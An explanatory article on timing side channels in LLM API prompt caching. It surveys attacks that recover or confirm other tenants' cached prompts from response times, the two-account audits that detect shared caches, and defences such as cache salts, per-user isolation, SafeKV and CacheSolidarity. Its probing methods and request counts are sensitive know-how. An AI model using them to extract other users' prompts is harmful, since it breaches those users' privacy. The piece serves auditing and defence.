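# Defences against timing leaks from prompt caching in LLM APIs

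## How a shared prompt cache reveals other users' prompts

Providers of large language models (LLMs) use prompt caching to avoid repeating work. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider's servers store the intermediate results of processing it. When a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the servers load those results and compute only the part that differs. This saves the provider processor time and gives the customer a faster answer.

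When many customers, or tenants, share one prompt cache, a tenant can infer from a fast response that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. This is a timing side channel, a leak of information through a system's response time. To limit the leak, providers can give each tenant a separate cache (cache isolation), let tenants share only some of the stored text (selective sharing), refuse to match short beginnings, or delay fast responses so that they look slow (padding). The value of each defence depends on what an attacker could learn without it, and for how many requests.

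### Prefill, the KV cache and the time saved

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it responds in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of its response. In decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one by one. During prefill, every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The server stores these vectors in the KV cache because every decoding step uses them. Prompt caching keeps them after the request ends.

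In almost all chat models, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "How do you do?", where the two occurrences of "do" produce different vectors, whereas "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging" produce the same vectors for their first two words. A server can therefore reuse cached keys and values only for a prefix, meaning a run of tokens at the start of a prompt, that exactly matches the start of an earlier prompt. If two prompts differ in their first word, the server can reuse nothing, however similar the rest.

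Serving engines find these matches in different ways. The open-source engine vLLM cuts a prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and gives each block a key that also covers the blocks before it:

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Changing one token changes the keys of its block and every later block. SGLang, another open-source engine, stores prefixes in a tree and can match them token by token. In their basic form, neither method checks who sent the prompt, so one tenant's request can match a prefix cached from another tenant's request.

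When the server finds a stored prefix (a cache hit), prefill is shorter than when it has to compute the whole prompt (a cache miss). This reduces the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difference for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Prefill takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and the A100 performs at most 312 trillion a second, so each token takes roughly 0.045 milliseconds. Loading a stored token's key and value from memory takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth of that.

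Caching saves very little time per token, but prompts run to thousands of tokens. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the TTFT was 149.6 ms without the cache and 32.8 ms with it. With a prefix of 1,447 tokens, it was 104.1 ms and 38.7 ms. Addagada took the times from the server's own counters, so they exclude network delay, and confirmed that fewer than 1% of the lookups meant to miss the cache had hit it. A customer measuring over the internet sees the same gap with added noise. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the gap widens with longer prefixes and larger models and narrows on busy servers.

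### What an attacker may want, and what it costs

The attacker in this literature is an ordinary customer who can send prompts and time the responses, but has no access to the servers or to anyone else's account. Each of these timed prompts, or probes, tests whether the cache holds text that begins the same way. The number of probes needed depends on how much the attacker already knows.

The most ambitious goal is to reconstruct text the attacker knows nothing about. If the engine matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker must guess all 16 correctly before seeing any timing signal. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Addagada counts about 10⁸³ possible blocks, which is too many to search. If the engine matches single tokens, the attacker can find one token before trying the next, which takes at most one pass through the vocabulary per token. A language model that proposes likely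 continuations cuts this to a handful of guesses for most words.

Picking among known candidates takes much less work, because the work grows only with the number of candidates. Someone who holds several supposedly leaked system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text) could test which one is in use.

The attack that needs the fewest requests is confirming one guessed value in a known template. Pennas and colleagues describe a customer-support service that puts a line with the customer's name and account number before each query. An attacker who knows the wording can insert a name and see whether the response comes back fast. Each guess takes one request, and large cache blocks don't prevent this because the attacker already knows the rest of the block. Trying every eight-digit account number would take up to 10⁸ requests, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the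 attacker knows the digits that identify the branch or issuer.

The figure of one request optimistically assumes that the attacker can clearly tell a hit from a miss. If the template's opening is already in the cache, a correct guess saves only the work from the guessed field onwards. For a single block of 16 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues' estimate implies a saving of about 0.7 ms, which network noise can easily hide. The signal is strong when a long stretch of known text follows the field. The attacker must also reproduce everything before the field exactly. A hit shows only that someone sharing the cache sent the text recently. It does not identify the sender's account, although an account number in the text may be enough to identify the person concerned.

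Three attack papers established the threat, and they pursued different goals:

- Song and colleagues recovered system prompts token by token from the TTFT of a local SGLang server, with 89% accuracy and about 111 queries per recovered token.
- Wu and colleagues also rebuilt prompts token by token on a local SGLang server, but their signal was the order in which the server returned a batch of requests, which depends on how much of each request is in the cache.
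- Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, recovered the variable fields of medical prompts whose template they knew, getting the exact disease in 62% of cases and a precise description of symptoms in 13.5%.

Ranking these attacks by their success rates would mean very little, because the rates measure different things. Song and colleagues' 89% is their accuracy in recovering tokens. Of their 200 target prompts, the 100 most successful recoveries averaged 11.58 tokens each, which is an opening phrase. Wu and colleagues report 99% when the attacker knows the template, 98% when the attacker knows the user's input and wants the template, and 95% when the attacker knows neither, but they count a partly recovered prompt as a success. With no prior knowledge, they recovered 56 of their 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts completely and 102 in part. Zheng and colleagues' 62% is the success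 rate for a single field.

Addagada makes the same general point about comparing rates, but classifies Wu and colleagues' attack as choosing among known candidates, whereas their paper describes reconstructing prompts.

Comparisons within one paper are more informative, because the set-up stays the same. Wu and colleagues needed 60 requests to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height when they knew the prompt's template. Recovering a whole prompt with no prior knowledge took about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses on average, depending on the kind of prompt. Recovering the single token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. Background knowledge also helped in *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where training a guessing model on the victim's subject area cut the requests per token by a factor of up to 12.48.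 This test was again run on the researchers' own server.

### Testing whether a provider shares its cache

These leaks do not affect customers whose provider keeps each tenant's cache separate, but customers cannot see directly whether it does. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) devised a test that needs only two accounts and a way to measure response times. One account plays the victim and the other the attacker. The accounts belong to different organizations when testing for sharing across all customers, and to two users in the same organization when testing for sharing within it.

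Each prompt consists of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, and each letter counts as one token. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵, so an accidental hit on a stranger's text is practically impossible. To attempt a hit, the auditors send a random prompt from the victim account, then send another from the attacker account that shares the first 95% of it. To produce a miss, they send a fresh random prompt. They limit every response to one token, so the total response time equals the TTFT, and collect 250 timings of each kind in random order.

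If the two accounts share no cache, both procedures produce only misses and the two sets of times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues check this with a one-sided, two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t it compares the share of attempted hits that arrived within t with the share of misses that did so, and it takes the largest excess:

D = maxₜ [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

A large D means the attempted hits were faster. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, so it suits network timings, which have long tails. The auditors set the significance level at 10⁻⁸, so the test would almost never detect a cache by chance at a provider that has none.

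A provider may run many servers with separate caches, so the attacker's request might not reach the cache that a single victim request filled. Gu and colleagues therefore tried 1, 5 and then 25 victim requests per timing measurement, stopping at the first significant result, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the repeated attempts. With 25 victim requests per measurement, a test used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models they audited.

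An audit in September and early October 2024 found caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization, as the companies' documentation stated.

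Gu and colleagues also used average precision to measure how well the timings separated attempted hits from misses. Perfect separation would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 here. The score was near 0.8 for most providers. Some attempted hits probably went to the wrong server and were actually misses, which lowers the score.

These results are now out of date. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) ran a similar test in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. It did find sharing between customers who reached the same three providers through OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwarded their requests under its own credentials.

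A positive result from such a test is strong evidence of a shared cache, but a negative one is much weaker evidence of separate caches. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from timing, even though DeepSeek's responses reported how many tokens had come from it. Fahey had the same problem with OpenAI. With both roles on one account, the reported token counts showed cache hits, but the timing test result was not significant (p = 0.13). Anyone repeating the audit should record the token counts as well as the times.

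### Could an attacker read a whole prompt?

The audit shows that an attacker can check a long guess, but Gu and colleagues tried and failed to read an unknown prompt token by token from a commercial provider. One wrong token ruins the attempt, because every later guess builds on it and cannot match. They also could not reliably detect one additional cached token. This is unsurprising, since one more cached token saves about 0.045 ms on a small model, while the average TTFTs in Fahey's direct tests ranged from 0.29 to 0.90 seconds.

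An attacker has to send a prompt to find out whether it is in the cache, and sending it adds it to the cache. A fast response to a later probe may therefore result from the attacker's own earlier request, so repeating the measurement doesn't average out the noise as it normally would.

Gu and colleagues thought Song and colleagues' attack was unlikely to threaten real services because it ran without network delay, relied on knowledge of the kind of prompt it was looking for, cleared the cache between measurements, and, in the version they read, took over 200 measurements per token. They did not rule out extraction, and they made an exception for known templates with blanks for personal information, where the attacker has far fewer possibilities to distinguish. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector over three public collections of chat prompts and found personal details in 19% to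 27% of the prompts.

Since then, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, have extracted a short text from a production service under conditions close to that exception. They used an intermediary that pooled its customers under one identity, and recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted from a second account. They chose each word from four known options, and the whole experiment took 258 requests. They relied on the count of cached tokens in each response, which on that route was exact to a single token, and used control requests to separate the victim's cache entries from the attacker's own. The same procedure would need 98,370 requests with 2,048 options per word, and in their live runs with eight options per word it stopped without an answer.

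## Separating customers' caches and disclosing the boundaries

Cache isolation stops these attacks because one tenant's requests cannot match entries that another tenant created. A provider can isolate tenants with a cache salt, a value that the server mixes into the keys of the stored blocks.

### How a salt separates tenants

Block keys normally depend only on tokens, as Addagada points out. With a salt s, the chain of keys becomes:

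h₀ = H(s, tokens of block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

Suppose Alice and Bob send the same prompt under different salts. Their first blocks hold the same tokens but have different keys, which makes every later key different too. When Bob's request arrives, the engine looks for his first block, finds nothing and computes the whole prompt. Bob gets a cache miss even if he guessed every token of Alice's prompt correctly.

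vLLM works this way. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a request can carry an optional `cache_salt`, which goes into the hash of the first block only. When a reviewer asked why the other blocks didn't need it, dr75 (2025), the contributor who wrote the code, replied that each block inherits the salt through the previous block's hash. The model never sees the salt, so it has no effect on the answer.

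A weak hash function can defeat a salt by letting an attacker construct different inputs with the same key. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, found such a collision in vLLM in about 30 minutes on two processor cores. vLLM has since switched to the stronger SHA-256 by default. An attacker who can send the victim's salt can also defeat it. A server can prevent this by deriving the salt from the signed-in account. If customers choose their own salts, they need values that nobody else can guess.

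### Who can still probe whom

A salt protects tenants only from people outside the boundary. With per-user caches, no other account can hit a user's entries. With per-workspace caches, members of a workspace (a subdivision a company sets up for a team or project) can probe one another, but other teams cannot. With per-organization caches, anyone in the company can probe anyone else there. Gu and colleagues call this a slight risk because the organization's owner decides who joins. It could still matter if, for example, a chief executive's prompts contain business data other employees should not see.

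These boundaries follow the provider's accounts, which may not correspond to the people who write the prompts. A company that runs a chatbot usually sends all its users' prompts through its own account, so those users can probe for one another's cached prompts even if the provider gives every account a separate cache. To prevent this, the company has to separate its users itself.

A company can separate its own users' caches without help from the provider. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends putting a hard-to-guess user or session identifier directly after the system prompt and changing it periodically. Users still share the cached system prompt, but cache matches between them end at the identifier. Unlike a salt, the identifier is part of the prompt, so the model reads it and the company pays for it.

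### Keeping the operator out

A provider that derives salts from account details can reproduce every customer's salt. Its staff could then send guessed prompts under a customer's salt and time the responses. At most providers this adds little risk, because the operator can read the prompts anyway. It matters at Tinfoil, which runs models inside secure enclaves, hardware-protected areas designed to keep even the operator from reading their contents.

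*Architecting secure prompt caching* (Verma and Servan-Schreiber, July 2026) describes how Tinfoil prevents itself from probing its customers' caches. Its client software generates a secret, or accepts one from the customer, and encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave derives the salt from this secret and the customer's authenticated identity. The secret prevents Tinfoil's probing, and the identity ties the cache to the right customer.

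A new secret for each session would also keep Tinfoil out, but it would waste much of the cache. A programmer's coding agent, for example, would have to reprocess the same instruction file every session. Tinfoil therefore reuses the same secret across sessions.

Tinfoil also had to protect the way it assigns requests to servers. Each running copy of the model has its own cache, so a router inside the enclave tries to send a customer's repeated prompts to the same copy. The router chooses the copy using both the customer's secret and a Tinfoil secret, so that neither party can steer a request to a particular copy.

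Customers who neither use the official software nor supply a secret get a salt derived from their API key, which protects them from other customers but not from Tinfoil. The design also depends on the enclave keeping its memory hidden from the operator, who could otherwise read both the prompts and the secret.

### What isolation costs

With isolated caches, each tenant's first request must compute a prefix even if another tenant has already cached it. OpenAI's published prices for GPT-5.6 and later models give a rough idea of the cost. Writing a prefix to the cache for the default 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, while reading it back costs 0.1 times the ordinary input price on most of these models.

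Take the ordinary price of processing the prefix once as one unit. Suppose N requests share that prefix, come from k customers with separate caches, and all arrive within the cache lifetime. Each customer's first request writes the prefix and the others read it:

cost = 1.25k + 0.1(N − k)

For 100 requests, this gives:

| Arrangement | Writes | Reads | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cache | 1 | 99 | 11.15 |
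| Ten isolated customers, ten requests each | 10 | 90 | 21.5 |
| A hundred isolated customers, one request each | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| No caching | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The cost depends most on the number of requests per customer. By this formula, isolated caches are cheaper than no caching once customers average about 1.28 requests each. With two requests each, the total falls to 67.5. Customers who expect to use a prefix only once can avoid the 25% surcharge by telling OpenAI not to cache it.

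Cheaper cache reads raise the relative cost of isolation because they reduce the shared cache's cost by a larger proportion. On the two OpenAI models that charge 0.05 times the input price for reads, the shared cache costs 6.2 units and isolating ten customers costs 17, so isolation costs 2.7 times as much, up from 1.9.

Prices only approximate the computation used. OpenAI warns that the cache lifetime it sells determines who gets the cached price and does not guarantee that the server reuses the stored tensors. The calculation also leaves out memory. Ten customers with isolated caches need ten copies of the same prefix, and those copies can push other entries out of the cache.

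In the example, different customers use the same long prefix. Gu and colleagues think this is unlikely, and argue that per-user caches should therefore keep many of the benefits of a shared one, but they did not measure this. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which 9% to 60% of requests shared a prefix with another request from the same user. Up to 30% shared one with a different user's request, which at the upper end is too much reuse to dismiss.

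The effect depends on the kind of traffic. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026), a paper on routing requests between regions, reports reuse in two datasets. Toniolo and colleagues built the first to match the reuse patterns in a week of production traffic. Its 4,984 users sent roughly 507 requests each, many in long conversations. Reuse within each user's own requests was 89.4%, and sharing across users added only 0.3 percentage points. The second dataset, WildChat, has about 1.7 requests per user. Reuse within users was 4.7%, and sharing across users added about 28 percentage points, which Toniolo and colleagues attribute to shared templates and a common system prompt.

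Per-user caches would therefore remove almost none of the reuse in the production-based dataset and about 85% of the reuse in WildChat. But WildChat comes from a public chatbot, whose users would look like a single customer to a model provider. Per-organization caches would preserve that reuse unless the chatbot's developer separated its own users, which suggests that isolation is a greater burden for application developers than for providers.

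### What providers changed and what they do now

Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, including ending cache sharing between organizations and updating documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding API. The audited chat models at OpenAI and Anthropic needed no fix because their cache sharing already stayed within the documented boundary.

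Other changes are harder to attribute to the audit. Fireworks, which shared its cache among all customers in 2024, now keeps a separate cache for each account on its serverless service, where customers share hardware. It cites data leakage and timing attacks as reasons but does not mention the audit. Anthropic moved from per-organization to per-workspace caches on February 5, 2026, to keep workspaces' data separate.

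Some services still share caches more widely. According to W&B's *Prefix caching*, the documentation for Weights & Biases' model-hosting service, requests with the same prefix may reuse cached work across callers unless customers set a salt. The table compares this default with those of other services, including the current rules in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

| Service | Who shares a cache by default | How long entries last | How to separate users further |
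|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | One organization in one processing region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as chosen; at most 24 hours | `prompt_cache_key` |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, as chosen | More workspaces |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | One organization | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, as chosen | Separate organizations |
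| Fireworks, serverless | One account | Usually several minutes, up to several hours | Isolation key |
| Fireworks, dedicated deployment | Everyone who uses the deployment | Usually several minutes, up to several hours | Isolation key |
| W&B Inference | Potentially all callers | No figure given | `cache_salt` |

The exceptions for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud matter to companies that use workspaces to separate their teams. If such a company moves from Anthropic's API to Bedrock, its teams share a cache again, even though they use the same models.

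On Fireworks' dedicated deployments, one customer rents the hardware, so only that customer's own users share the prompt cache. Fireworks calls the timing risk minor. Customers who want to remove it can send an isolation key with each request, and requests with different keys don't share cached prompts.

OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` serves a similar purpose for an application with many users. The developer gives each user a stable key, and OpenAI keeps separate "cache accounting" for each key, even for identical prefixes. OpenAI says this helps prevent users from probing one another. This is a weaker promise than Fireworks makes, because "accounting" could refer to billing and reported token counts rather than to the stored tensors. A developer who needs full separation should also test response times. Each user's first request also has to write the common system prompt again, so the application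 incurs the costs in the earlier table.

Anyone who runs vLLM directly has to set up isolation themselves, because requests without a salt share one cache. In May 2025 the GitHub Advisory Database (2025) listed this as a vulnerability. With a prefix of 8 tokens, response times distinguished cache hits from misses with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The CVE entry, *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates its severity at 2.6 out of 10.

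The advisory lists the code that added `cache_salt` as the fix, so installing the update does not close the leak unless the operator also sends salts. During review, dr75 noticed that the code covered only vLLM's newer engine. Operators of the older engine could have sent a salt without being warned that it had no effect.

### What customers need to know

Gu and colleagues argue that providers should disclose how widely they share their caches. If a company learns that its provider shares a cache within each organization, for example, it could create separate organizations for groups of employees who should not see one another's data.

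Besides the boundary, customers need to know how long prompts stay cached, because that is how long an attacker has to find them. They also need to know whether caching and sharing happen by default, and how to opt out of either.

OpenAI covers all of these points. It caches by default, but on GPT-5.6 and later a developer can keep a sensitive prompt out of the cache by choosing "explicit" mode and marking nothing for caching. Developers must do this in advance because customers cannot delete cache entries. Anthropic generally caches only when a request enables it, although it automatically caches the results of some tools, such as web search. W&B explains its default and how to opt out, but it does not say how long entries last or mention timing attacks, so a customer may not see why the salt matters.

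Disclosing cache boundaries gives customers a claim they can check with the two-account test, though it doesn't stop an attack. Customers should test the route their requests take, because a provider's description may not be accurate for those who reach the provider through another company.

### How a gateway can undo the separation

Gateways such as OpenRouter give developers a single interface to many providers. Because OpenRouter uses its own credentials by default, each provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organization with a shared cache.

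Fahey's CacheProbe, presented in May 2026, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, through OpenRouter in its default mode, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider keys. For each route, Fahey ran the test with one account as both victim and attacker, and with two separate accounts. Each of the 18 combinations of provider, route and account setup had 250 pairs of attempted cache hits and misses. The prompts were 4,096 random tokens long, and the attacker's version matched the first 3,891.

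Fahey looked for a significant difference in timing (p < 10⁻⁸) and checked the cached-token counts that some providers report. The counts indicated a cache if they showed over 90% of the expected prefix as cached in more than half of the attempted hits.

Direct calls kept the accounts separate, but OpenRouter's default mode led to sharing at all three providers:

- At Groq, the token counts indicated a hit rate of 100% between accounts, although the timing difference was not significant (p = 0.0017).
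- At Fireworks, the timings gave clear evidence of sharing (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵).
- At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests reported cached tokens from the other account.

The OpenAI figure is well below Fahey's 50% threshold, but with random prompts even a few hits are evidence of sharing. The figure may be low because many of the attacker's requests reached a different server.

When customers used their own provider keys, Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts, which points to OpenRouter's shared credentials rather than its routing as the cause. The providers had described their boundaries accurately, but separating caches by organization could not separate customers whom OpenRouter had placed in the same organization.

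OpenRouter customers can protect themselves by supplying their own keys or calling providers directly, but they lose some of the gateway's convenience and pricing benefits. Fahey would prefer gateways to pass on an identifier for each customer and providers to keep a separate cache for each identifier. Fireworks' isolation key already allows this. Fahey considered OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` a partial solution because it only influenced which server handled a request, so two customers could still end up on the same server. According to OpenAI's current documentation, the key has a stronger role on GPT-5.6 and later models, which came out after these tests.

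Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation but received no response, and the paper reports no fix.

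## Sharing only prefixes that hold nothing private

Under full isolation, the provider recomputes text for each customer even when that text, such as a common set of instructions, would reveal nothing about anyone. Selective sharing avoids some of this recomputation while keeping private text in separate caches. To decide which prefixes are safe to share, the provider can examine the text, watch which customers reuse it, or fix the point in each prompt where private text begins.

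### Classifying the text

SafeKV decides by content. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, built it on SGLang's prefix tree. Each cache entry records which account created it and whether other accounts may use it. SafeKV sets this permission in five steps:

1. Every new entry starts as private, so only its creator can reuse it.
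2. In the background, a set of rules searches the text for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and ID numbers.
3. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, looks for private details that the rules missed, such as an email address spelled out in words.
4. If the small model is unsure, the large model that serves the customers checks the text again, together with the recent conversation.
5. If the text passes, SafeKV marks the entry as shareable.

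When a request arrives, the server follows the matching cache entries from the start of the prompt and stops at the first private entry that belongs to another customer. The privacy checks don't delay the response, but other customers cannot reuse an entry until it has passed them.

In Chu and colleagues' tests, the rules took about 0.1 ms per prompt and the small model took 113 to 125 ms. Fewer than 8% of requests reached the large model. On personal data in four languages, the rules alone were 37% to 39% accurate and the small model about 97%. The small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50% on longer prompts, where a detail may identify someone only when combined with earlier text. Using DeepSeek-R1 for the final check raised accuracy on these prompts above 90%.

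To test the defence, Chu and colleagues probed repeatedly for prompts containing 54 kinds of personal data. On average, in more than 94% of the probing periods, the attacker could not reliably tell a hit on private text from a miss.

SafeKV was tested on a server with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, using multi-turn chats with personal data added. Compared with a fully shared cache, per-user isolation increased the time to first token (TTFT) by 50.41% on Qwen3-235B and 118% on DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV increased it by 11.74% and 34.28%, so its TTFT was about 26% and 38% lower than under isolation. Across all the workloads tested, SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of isolation. For short, single requests, where little can be reused, all the methods had similar response times.

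### What a wrong label leaks or wastes

A false negative occurs when SafeKV marks private text as shareable. For that entry, an attacker gets the same timing signal as in an undefended cache. A false positive keeps harmless text private, so the server has to recompute it for other customers. The server also has to recompute everything after it, because a prefix match cannot resume beyond a private entry. A false positive near the start of a long common prompt therefore wastes almost all the possible savings.

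Chu and colleagues express the probability that a private block becomes shareable as a product:

P(leak) = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

Here α₁ is the share of private blocks that the rules miss, α₂ is the share of those that the small model also misses, and α₃ is the share of the blocks missed by both that the large model misses too. If the rules miss 61% of private blocks and the small model misses 3% of those, about 1.8% get past both. If the small model instead misses half, as it might on long prompts, about 30% do.

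The large model catches some of these errors, but it checks a block only when the small model's confidence is low. When the small model is wrong with high confidence, α₃ is effectively 1 for that block, so multiplying by the large model's ordinary error rate would understate the leak.

Pennas and colleagues could not obtain SafeKV's code, so they rebuilt the system on vLLM. Their version protected 96.95% of the prompts containing secrets in four public datasets. It missed "I work in the only bakery in the city" and "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveal something personal without containing a name or number. It also missed "john dot smith at protonmail dot com", the kind of disguised address that the small model was supposed to catch.

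*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), a paper on a defence that delays responses instead of isolating entries, also tested SafeKV. On a model with 1.8 billion parameters, SafeKV cut the success rate of Song and colleagues' attack from 6.2% without a defence to 2.0%. On two larger models, the rate fell from 92.4% and 33.4% to 0.5%. Two other attacks failed completely. SafeKV did not slow down public prompts, as long as the classifier labelled them correctly and ran in the background.

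To limit the damage from false negatives, SafeKV monitors each shared entry and can make it private again. It computes a reuse diversity ratio over a short period:

RDR = number of different accounts / number of hits

An attacker who repeatedly probes an entry from one account lowers this ratio. In a test with five-second periods, SafeKV withdrew the entry once the ratio fell below a threshold, and the attacker's AUC dropped to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

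However, the paper describes two opposite rules for when SafeKV withdraws an entry. In the design section, it does so when the ratio is unusually high for text that only one customer had used before. In the security analysis and the test, it does so when the ratio is low. An attacker could evade the low-ratio rule by sending each probe from a new account. Both rules also act only after a hit, which is too late to stop an attacker who needs to confirm just one guess.

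Even harmless text can reveal something private by being in the cache. For example, many applications search a collection of documents and insert the best matches into the prompt, so the choice of document depends on the user's question. Sun and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Where the Savings Go* with 48 Wikipedia articles. Their attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to pick which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% by chance. A classifier that looks for personal data would let customers share all four passages.

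Classifying text is appealing because so little of it is private. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed prompts built from a public search dataset and found that users had written only 8.8% of the text. A detector marked 2.3% of the users' text as personal data, or 0.2% of the whole prompt. The system shares all unmarked text, even if it follows a private word or appears at a different position in the prompt. It recomputes some tokens to preserve answer quality. This reduced the TTFT by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing. Attackers who tried to infer the hidden words from the shared ones recovered 2.2% exactly and 6.4% in meaning. But these figures assume that the detector marked the right words, and a detector for personal data may overlook a company's plans or source code.

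### Watching who reuses a prefix

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues presented in March 2026, does not examine the text. It records which account created each block and flags the places where different accounts' prompts diverge. It applies three rules:

- On a cache miss, the sender becomes the owner of the new blocks, which start without a flag.
- When a request reuses another account's unflagged blocks, CacheSolidarity allows it but flags the last block the two prompts have in common.
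- When a later request reaches a flagged block, it can continue to the next cached block only if the sender owns that block. Otherwise, the server computes the rest of the prompt.

Suppose Alice sends a customer-support template followed by her name, and Bob then sends the same template followed by his. Bob's request reuses the cached template, and CacheSolidarity flags the template's last block. When Alice returns, she can still reuse her whole prompt because she owns the blocks after the flagged one. If an attacker guesses Alice's name correctly, the server reuses the template but computes the name again, so the attacker sees no further speedup.

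This keeps the common template shared without anyone having to identify it, but it can also isolate harmless text. If two customers attach different public documents to the same template, a third customer cannot reuse either document.

Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with per-user isolation. They tested ten models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, running the 70-billion-parameter model on H100 GPUs and the others on an A100. Their prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats, with the private words replaced by alternatives. In each of five workloads, ten users, including one attacker, sent 100 requests apiece at a combined rate of ten per second.

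When users repeated only their own prompts, CacheSolidarity performed about the same as isolation. It helped most when users shared prompts with one another but never repeated their own, because isolated caches then produced no hits. Averaged over the five workloads, CacheSolidarity came within 5% to 10% of a fully shared cache. The checks added 0.007 ms per request.

In the same tests, SafeKV was usually slower than CacheSolidarity. Its small classifier model took 2.6 seconds per check on the average workload, far longer than in Chu and colleagues' tests, partly because it ran on the same GPU as the main model. Some prefixes left the cache before SafeKV had approved them. On the 70-billion-parameter model, where the classifier had its own GPU, SafeKV came much closer to CacheSolidarity's speed. A provider comparing the two should therefore include the cost of hardware for the classifier.

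### When CacheSolidarity turns isolation off

A component called the Activator applies isolation only when the response times of cache hits and misses differ enough to exploit. Before deployment, the operator measures response times on the chosen model and hardware at various request rates and prompt lengths, then calculates how much the distributions of hit and miss times overlap for each combination. An overlap of 100% means the two are indistinguishable.

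During operation, the Activator looks up the overlap for the recent request rate and average prompt length. If the overlap exceeds a threshold θ, the Activator turns isolation off, although CacheSolidarity still records owners and flags. If the operator never measured that combination of rate and length, isolation stays on. Pennas and colleagues ran their main performance and security tests with θ set to 100%, which keeps isolation on all the time.

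In a ten-minute test of Llama2-13B on an A100, a threshold of about 60% was enough to stop every attack. Pennas and colleagues recommend 80% to 100% for privacy-critical services, 50% to 70% for general use and 20% to 40% where speed matters most.

The lower settings look risky given Sun and Xiao's results. They measured an attacker's advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. For 1,024-token texts on a server running at a quarter to half of its capacity, measuring a probe's own time to first token gave an advantage of at most 0.19. Timing other requests queued around the probe gave at least 0.98.

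An Activator that uses only each request's own TTFT could therefore turn isolation off while the cache still leaks. Sun and Xiao did not test this directly, because the public code lacks the Activator. Until someone tests it, keeping isolation always on is safer.

### What leaks before and after a flag

Pennas and colleagues proved that when isolation is on, an attacker's hits and misses do not depend on other users' text, with two exceptions. CacheSolidarity cannot protect the first block of a prompt, because there is no earlier block to flag. And if the attacker is the first to reuse a victim's prefix and guesses correctly, the server allows the hit before setting the flag.

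To estimate how often these exceptions matter, Pennas and colleagues used a language model to guess the private words in real prompts. The table shows what percentage of the prompts containing secrets each exception would expose.

| Dataset | Correct guess on the first try | Secret in the first block |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 5.03% | 0.01% |
| OASST1 | 3.8% | 1.08% |
| ShareGPT | 2.63% | 1.35% |
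| Flan | 1.51% | 0.12% |

Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of these prompts, about the same as SafeKV.

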